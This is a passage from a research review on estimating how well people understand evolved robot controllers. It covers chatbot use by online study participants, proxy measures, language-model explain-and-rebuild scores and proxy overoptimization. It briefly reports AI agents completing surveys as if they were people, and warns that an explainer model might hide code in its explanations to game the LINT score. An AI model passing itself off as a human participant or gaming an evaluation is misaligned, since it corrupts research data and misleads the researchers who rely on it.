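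Researchers can spot unequal fitness by plotting each controller's prediction score against its fitness. Suppose the trees have fitness between 0.10 and 0.18, the networks have fitness between 0.22 and 0.30, and people predict the trees better. The trees may be easier to predict only because their robots are weaker and do less. If the two fitness ranges overlap, adding fitness to the mixed model can correct for modest differences. If they don't overlap, as in this example, no analysis can separate the effect of the notation from the effect of fitness, and the researchers need new controllers.

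### Participants who use a language model

Online participants can have a chatbot answer the questions. To find out how common this is, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys on drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or said they had used AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants from the recruitment platform Prolific and 83.7 per cent from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm which answers came from a model, and some Mechanical Turk workers may have reported using AI only because they were clicking at random.

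Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a more reassuring study. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't check. The figures don't contradict those of Xu and Malkin, because the Prolific study looked for chatbots that complete a whole survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing these chatbots from people who get help with some of their answers. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. A controller study has to guard against both problems.

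Chatbot use is an especially serious risk in a prediction test because participants can paste the text of a tree into a chatbot more easily than a video. If the chatbot traces the tree correctly, scores rise mainly in the text group, which is also what researchers would expect if the notation helped people. Suppose people score 60 per cent on their own and 95 per cent with a chatbot. The text group's average then rises by about 3 points if 8 per cent of the group use one, and by about 29 points if 84 per cent do.

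The error could also make scores too low. Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4 per cent of the people they flagged passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others, although the chatbots they tried answered it correctly. They suspect that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

Chatbot use is harder to spot in a multiple-choice test, because participants have nothing to paste and can send the chatbot a screenshot. The flagged participants typically took longer than the others, so very short completion times are not a reliable sign. Counting how often people leave the survey page missed many suspected users and raised many false alarms. Researchers can log whether anyone copies the controller's text and ask for a written reason after a few predictions. They can also add a simple open question. When Xu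 and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4 per cent of the flagged answers mentioned a sphere, while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. On Prolific, the share of flagged participants fell from 8 per cent to zero after such a request, though with 50 people per group this could be chance. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested the request on software agents that fill in surveys by themselves. It reduced the number of completed surveys from 17 in 30 attempts to none for Claude's agent, and from 21 to seven for Perplexity's. Results may differ with newer agents or with participants who write more careful instructions. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) demonstrates bots, built through prompting alone, that can complete three typical behavioural experiments.

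Blocking copy and paste worked less well. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

Researchers should set their rules for excluding people before they see the scores, apply the same rules to every group, and report the results with and without the people they flagged. Copying the controller's text can't be grounds for exclusion on its own, because only people in the text groups could do it. For a study with 45 engineers per group, running the sessions in person or over a supervised video call may be simpler. If the engineers would normally have a language model at work, the researchers could allow it in a separate group, whose scores would measure what engineers and the model can do together.

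## Estimating understandability without participants

A study with people might cover 20 finished controllers, but evolution has to score every candidate it produces, and each run of the kilobot experiment produced about 4,400 new trees. If one person spent four minutes answering questions about each tree, a single run would take nearly 300 hours and yield only one person's answers per tree.

Researchers who want evolution to favour understandable controllers need a proxy for understandability that a computer can calculate without participants. Few of the proxies used for controllers have been tested on people.

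### Size and depth

The simplest proxy is size, which means counting nodes, conditions or lines. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that evolves lists of rules and charges each list for its conditions:

fitness = average performance − λ × number of conditions

The factor λ is the number of points subtracted from a list's performance score for each condition it contains. With λ = 2, a list that scores 200 with 12 conditions has a fitness of 176, which is lower than the fitness of 180 for a list that scores 190 with five conditions.

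*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) gives different symbols different weights, because a sine is harder to work out than a sum. The experts who will receive the controller can set these weights in advance, but the weights used in the experiments came from a commercial program for symbolic regression, not from tests of what people find hard.

Depth is the number of steps from the root of a tree to its furthest leaf. It penalizes nesting but not width, so a selector with 30 simple branches is no deeper than one with two.

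Both measures depend heavily on bloat. The frisbee tree, for example, shrank from 134 nodes to nine without changing what the robot did. Size also includes parts that hardly ever run, such as the unused states in den Toom's machines. Even when every part matters, a reader follows only one path through a decision tree to find the next command.

A program can also be fully readable and still surprise its readers. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines evolved programs that choose a container for each arriving item. It concludes that nobody could have told from reading two of the programs that they would beat a standard rule. The researchers worked out what one of these programs does by watching it run.

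Software engineers have tested whether size and similar measures reflect how well people understand code, though they used ordinary code instead of evolved controllers. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes an experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues with professional developers. None of the 121 measures tested accurately reflected how well the developers understood code. These included lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, the two measures that Guo and colleagues name for their evolved lander program. A later analysis of the same data combined several measures and found a small but significant relationship with understanding.

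Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested a newer measure, Cognitive Complexity. It adds one point for each break in a program's flow, such as a loop or a condition, and another for each level of nesting around that break. A loop with a condition inside it scores 1 + 2 = 3. They used data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. The measure correlated with how long people took and how understandable they rated the code, but results were mixed for whether they answered correctly.

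In a study of exam answers from an introductory Java course, cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting correlated with how well students traced a program's output, but not with how well they explained in words what it did. This suggests that a proxy can work for readability but not for understanding, though the programs were short and the result may not hold for larger ones.

### A formula fitted to 2,672 answers

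The weights in a proxy can come from people's answers instead of a researcher's judgement. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) ran an online survey about mathematical formulas, recruiting through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. They received 334 responses in about 35 days, each with answers to eight four-option multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,672 answers.

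Four of the eight questions measured simulatability. In one, people had to calculate (5x₁ + 1) ÷ cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. In others, people had to pick the graph that matches a formula.

The other four measured decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes. For example, is 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) always defined and bounded when x runs from −1 to 1? It is bounded, but it is undefined for positive values of x, where the sine is negative.

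The questions came from 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Virgolin and colleagues described each formula by four counts: its size (variables, constants and operations), the number of operations, the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, and the number of times one of those is nested directly inside another. They pooled the answers for all formulas with the same four counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups.

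Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score for a group is:

score = share of correct answers × average confidence

The score multiplies the share of right answers by the average confidence, so 80 per cent right with two-thirds confidence gives 53 per cent. Confidence is included because people who doubt their answer probably feel they have not grasped the formula. But multiplying the two hides overconfidence. A group with half its answers right and full confidence scores 50 per cent, the same as a group with every answer right and 50 per cent confidence, although the first group is far more likely to act on a mistake.

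A linear model fitted to the 73 groups gave this estimate, in per cent:

79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Virgolin and colleagues tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to all groups but one and using it to predict the scores of the group left out. The test R² was 0.545, so the model accounted for roughly half of the variation in scores. The mean error was 26 per cent.

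Consider two made-up steering formulas for a robot that measures the free space, in metres, to its left, to its right and in front. A positive output means a left turn.

- Formula A: turn rate = 0.8 × (left − right) + sin(front)
- Formula B: turn rate = 0.8 × (left − sin(cos(sin(right))))

| | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 | 8 |
| Operations | 4 | 5 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 1 | 3 |
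| Nested non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Estimated score | 72.1 | 55.8 |

Size alone can't separate A and B, but the fitted formula puts them 16 points apart, mostly because of the nesting. However, if the formula's mean error is 26 per cent of the true score, its estimates are typically off by about 19 points for A and 15 for B. If the mean error is 26 percentage points, they are off by more. Using the smaller error, and assuming errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the formula would put such a pair in the right order about 70 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to guide a search that makes thousands of comparisons, but not to support a claim that A is easier than B.

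For these two robots, the ranking may even be the wrong way round. The nested part of B's formula always lies between 0.51 and 0.84, so the robot turns left whenever it has more than 0.84 metres of space on its left, and turns right whenever it has less than 0.51. Anyone who notices this can predict these turns without calculating a sine. Robot A, in a corridor with equal space on both sides, steers right when the wall ahead is 4 metres away and left when it is 2 metres away. Its path is harder to predict than B's, even though its formula is easier to calculate. The survey asked only about the output of formulas, so its scores don't measure how well people can predict a robot's movements.

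The estimate is also doubtful for large formulas. A sum with 20 arithmetic operations and 41 symbols scores 61, which is better than B. The survey could not have tested a formula this large, because its formulas had a maximum depth of 4, which allows at most 31 symbols.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the estimate in genetic programming to search for formulas that both fit data well and score well. They ran the search 50 times on each of 13 datasets, with 1,000 formulas per generation for 100 generations, and compared it with a search that minimized formula size. Among the more accurate formulas from each search, those found with the estimate had significantly lower error on new data for nine of the datasets.

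On data about heating buildings, typical formulas from the two searches had these properties:

| | Search with the estimate | Search for small size |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 11 | 7 |
| Estimated score | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Error on new data | 0.087 | 0.141 |

The longer formula is more accurate and scores better because it avoids functions such as sine. Virgolin and colleagues think its larger number of features also helps the search keep a more varied population. They call the resulting formulas "arguably more interpretable", but they judged this by looking at examples, without asking new respondents.

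### Running time and file size

Counting symbols doesn't work well across notations, because a node in a tree and a weight in a network take different amounts of effort to understand. Kohler and colleagues (2025) therefore translate every learned policy into plain Python, which they call "unfolding", and measure the resulting program. The program shows every calculation in order, without library calls that would hide any of them.

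For a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, the unfolded version of a linear policy calculates a weighted sum of the car's position and speed for each of three actions (pushing left, doing nothing and pushing right). It then compares the sums and picks the action with the largest one.

Kohler and colleagues take two measurements:

- **Running time per step** stands in for the effort of working out one action.
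- **File size in bytes** stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Program length and running time can give conflicting estimates, because a long program can run quickly. For example, a balanced decision tree with 64 possible endings contains 63 conditions, but the program checks only six of them to reach an action.

The translation matters because larger policies took longer to run after unfolding. Before unfolding, policies of the same type took about the same time, even when one had many times more parameters than another, because the library code was so efficient.

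The researchers produced roughly 40,000 policies by training linear formulas, decision trees and small networks to imitate larger networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated walking and swimming robots, and 400 for Atari games. Trees scored as more interpretable than networks when judged by running time, but a network could score as more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by file size.

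No single type of policy balanced performance and interpretability best on every task. A network did best on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. On the lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. In Seaquest, a game with 180 input values, none of the simplified policies reached the required score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of running time.

Kohler and colleagues claim that their method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies. The studies they cite found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, and that models of the same type but different sizes differ in interpretability. The running times fit both findings. But those studies concerned models that sort or classify data, and nobody tested people on any of the 40,000 policies.

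The claim would also have been hard to refute, because either ranking would have matched something in the literature. When file size ranks networks as easier to understand, the researchers count this as agreement with Lipton, who argued that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree. A stronger test would measure how well people predict particular policies and check whether the slower policies are the ones they get wrong.

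The things that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for computers. A computer multiplies by 0.969 as quickly as by 1, but a person doesn't. Renaming a variable from "s[0]" to "distance_to_wall" makes the program easier for people to follow, even though it makes the file larger. People can also find shortcuts. At the bottom of the valley, if the car is moving at a speed of 0.02, its program pushes it in the direction it is already moving. A reader who notices this can predict how the car swings its way up the hill without calculating anything, while the program still has to calculate all three sums.

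For evolved controllers, running time has one clear advantage over size, because code that never runs doesn't add to it. If one of den Toom's three-state machines stayed in one state, its file size would reflect all three states, but its running time would reflect little more than one. Researchers should measure time per step, not per run, because a robot that crashes early makes fewer calculations and would otherwise seem easier to understand.

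### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Running time and size depend only on how much there is to read. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, try to measure whether a program can be put into words. Their LINT score uses one language model as an explainer and another as a rebuilder:

1. The explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language, and writes an explanation in everyday words. It may include numbers but must not go through the code line by line.
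2. A third model checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. The rebuilder receives only the explanation and the description of the programming language, and writes a new program.
4. The researchers run both programs and compare what they do.

For a set of n programs, the score is:

LINT = (1 ÷ n) × sum of B(original program, rebuilt program)

B measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The rebuilder makes five attempts for each program, and only the best counts.

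Bashir and colleagues first tested ten small C programs, such as one that calculates factorials, using GPT-4 for every role. All the rebuilt programs worked, giving a score of 1. The researchers then tested programs for the same tasks from a contest for deliberately unreadable code, and every reconstruction failed, giving a score of 0. Such simple tasks make the test easy to pass, because a model given only the description "this calculates factorials" can write the program.

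The second test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. A search algorithm produced 20 of the policies, and people wrote another 10. The researchers made the policies harder to read by adding 10 or 23 useless lines to the machine-made ones and 38 or 71 to the human-written ones.

| | As written | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
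| Machine-made: same action chosen | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Machine-made: same match results | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written: same action chosen | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written: same match results | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Scores fell when the researchers added useless lines, as they had predicted. With 23 useless lines, the reconstructions matched the originals' actions no better than a different policy picked at random from the machine-made set, which matched them 73 per cent of the time.

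The test shows that LINT detects useless code. In evolved controllers, useless code is mostly bloat, which a simplification program can remove beforehand. It remains open whether LINT can predict which of two compact trees people will understand better, because Bashir and colleagues assumed, without testing any readers, that extra lines make a program less interpretable. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

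A perfect score can also hide a misunderstanding. In one example, the original policy trains workers before spending resources on anything else. The rebuilt policy lacked this rule but behaved identically, because the player starts the game without enough resources for anything else. If the game began with more resources and buildings, the two policies might act differently, and someone who learned the policy from the explanation would then predict it wrongly. Researchers therefore need to compare the policies in unusual situations as well.

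The main objection is that a language model's understanding may not match a person's. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know more about strategy games than a beginner, or less about an unusual programming language than an engineer who uses it. A model can also keep track of far more conditions than a person can. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably rebuild some programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their LINT scores without making them any easier for people to understand.

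Scoring every candidate with LINT would also be expensive. With one explanation, one check and five reconstructions per candidate, scoring the 4,400 trees from one kilobot run would take at least 30,800 requests to a language model. Kohler and colleagues reject language models for large experiments because of this cost. Researchers could instead use LINT on only the few best controllers from each run.

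### Language models as stand-ins for participants

More recent work usually has a model predict behaviour instead of rebuilding a program. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, had both people and language models use explanations of agents' policies to predict what the agents would do, and report that their explanations made those predictions more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar measure in which the researchers train two models to imitate a third, one with explanations and one without:

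simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Subtracting the second accuracy serves the same purpose as the comparison group that receives only a description of the robot. Without this subtraction, a high score might reflect information the model already had.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how serious this problem is. They asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as a program that names a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, language models given no examples or explanations still scored above 70 per cent. Explanations usually added little, and they made predictions worse for one of the four language models.

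Replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_1" prevented the models from using this shortcut but created another. Poché and colleagues added a fake method whose explanations only give the profession each label stands for. It beat every real method, although its explanations contain no information about how the classifier works.

A model that stands in for participants in a robot study could take similar shortcuts. If it is told that the robots have to push a frisbee west, it may predict sensible behaviour without using the tree. Researchers can adapt three of Poché and colleagues' recommendations by including many situations in which the robot acts against its goal, adding a fake explanation that reveals only the goal, and using several language models.

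Researchers also need to check whether the models make the same predictions as people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) made this comparison on a task in which 28 people predicted a language model's answers to questions before and after reading its explanations. A language model doing the same task agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. After reading the explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

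*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which concerns how people change their beliefs, found that language models reproduced several overall patterns in human answers, but concluded that researchers have to check each model against human data for each hypothesis. A limited search found no study comparing LINT or any of these newer measures with people's predictions of evolved robot controllers.

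### Validating a proxy

To validate a proxy, researchers calculate how closely its values correspond to human scores for the same set of controllers. If the proxy is meant to estimate understanding, the human scores have to measure more than how well people predict a controller's next command.

Researchers must test a proxy on controllers they did not use to fit it. Virgolin and colleagues tested their formula on answers they had left out of the fitting, but those answers came from the same survey and concerned formulas from the same random generator. A stricter test would use evolved formulas, because selection may favour forms that seldom appear at random. For controllers, researchers could fit a proxy to trees from a foraging task and test it on trees from frisbee pushing. The meta-analysis of Cognitive Complexity is a good model, since its data came from other researchers' experiments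 and SonarSource, the company behind the measure, had already fixed the measure's rules.

Uncertainty in the human scores limits how well any proxy can appear to do:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between controllers. In the earlier example, controllers differ by a standard deviation of 10 points and each person answers 12 questions about one controller. If people get about 70 per cent right, five people per controller give a reliability of 0.58, so even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.76 with the scores. With 20 people per controller, that correlation rises to about 0.92.

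The number of controllers matters as much as the number of people. With 20 controllers, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 controllers, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Few robot laboratories have that many controllers from separate runs, but several labs could pool theirs and use the same questions.

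Researchers should also compare each proxy with controller size. If size predicts people's scores equally well, a more complicated measure adds nothing. The comparison should cover each notation separately, because a proxy that just scores every tree above every network can look accurate overall but doesn't help in choosing between two trees. Small controllers often do less, so researchers should also check that the proxy still predicts people's scores among controllers of similar fitness.

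### When evolution optimizes the proxy

A proxy that works on an ordinary set of controllers can fail once evolution selects for it. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.7 with people's scores, controllers three standard deviations above average on the proxy will be, on average, only 2.1 standard deviations above average in people's scores, because part of their high proxy value is error. Evolution makes this worse because it favors any feature that raises the proxy, including features unrelated to understanding.

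In *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming* (2023), Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues evolved formulas for six datasets, selecting for low error together with one or more of eight measures, including size, depth and the formula by Virgolin and colleagues. They then examined the most accurate formula that each version of the search found.

On the heating data, the search guided by Virgolin and colleagues' measure produced a formula with no inputs, which gave the same answer for every building. The search that minimized size also produced a constant on data about noise from aircraft wings. A constant is perfectly simulatable but useless, like a robot controller that always sends the same command.

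Selecting only for formulas with few non-arithmetic operations had the opposite effect. The formulas were accurate but too large for the researchers to analyse, because the measure did not penalise additions and multiplications.

The two studies also differ on how the fitted measure affects accuracy. On the heating data, Virgolin and colleagues obtained lower errors with it than with size, while Brotto Rebuli and colleagues obtained higher errors, averaging 10.1 on new data against 8.0 with size. The two studies used different selection methods, so the effect of a proxy seems to depend on the search as well as the measure.

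Brotto Rebuli and colleagues got better results when they used the four parts of the fitted measure as separate goals. That way, a formula could not make up for heavy nesting by being short. They can't tell whether this worked because the goals stayed separate or because the fitted weights need improvement. They also judged interpretability themselves, without participants.

Language-model scores carry the same risk. Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a goal, because the explainer might start hiding the code in its explanations. Evolution could also find programs that happen to be easy for the rebuilder to reconstruct.

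Researchers can reduce the damage by setting a minimum fitness, which rules out robots that do nothing, and by using one proxy during evolution and a different one to check the results. Preference-guided genetic programming updates its proxy while evolution runs, but it learns what people like rather than what they can predict.

The most direct check is to test people on some of the controllers that evolution selected. In an invented example, a proxy predicts that people will answer 75 per cent of questions correctly about ordinary controllers, and they get 74. For controllers evolved to maximize the proxy, it predicts 90 per cent, and people get 71. The researchers would have to either reject the proxy for that search, or refit it with the new answers, run evolution again and test people on the new winners.
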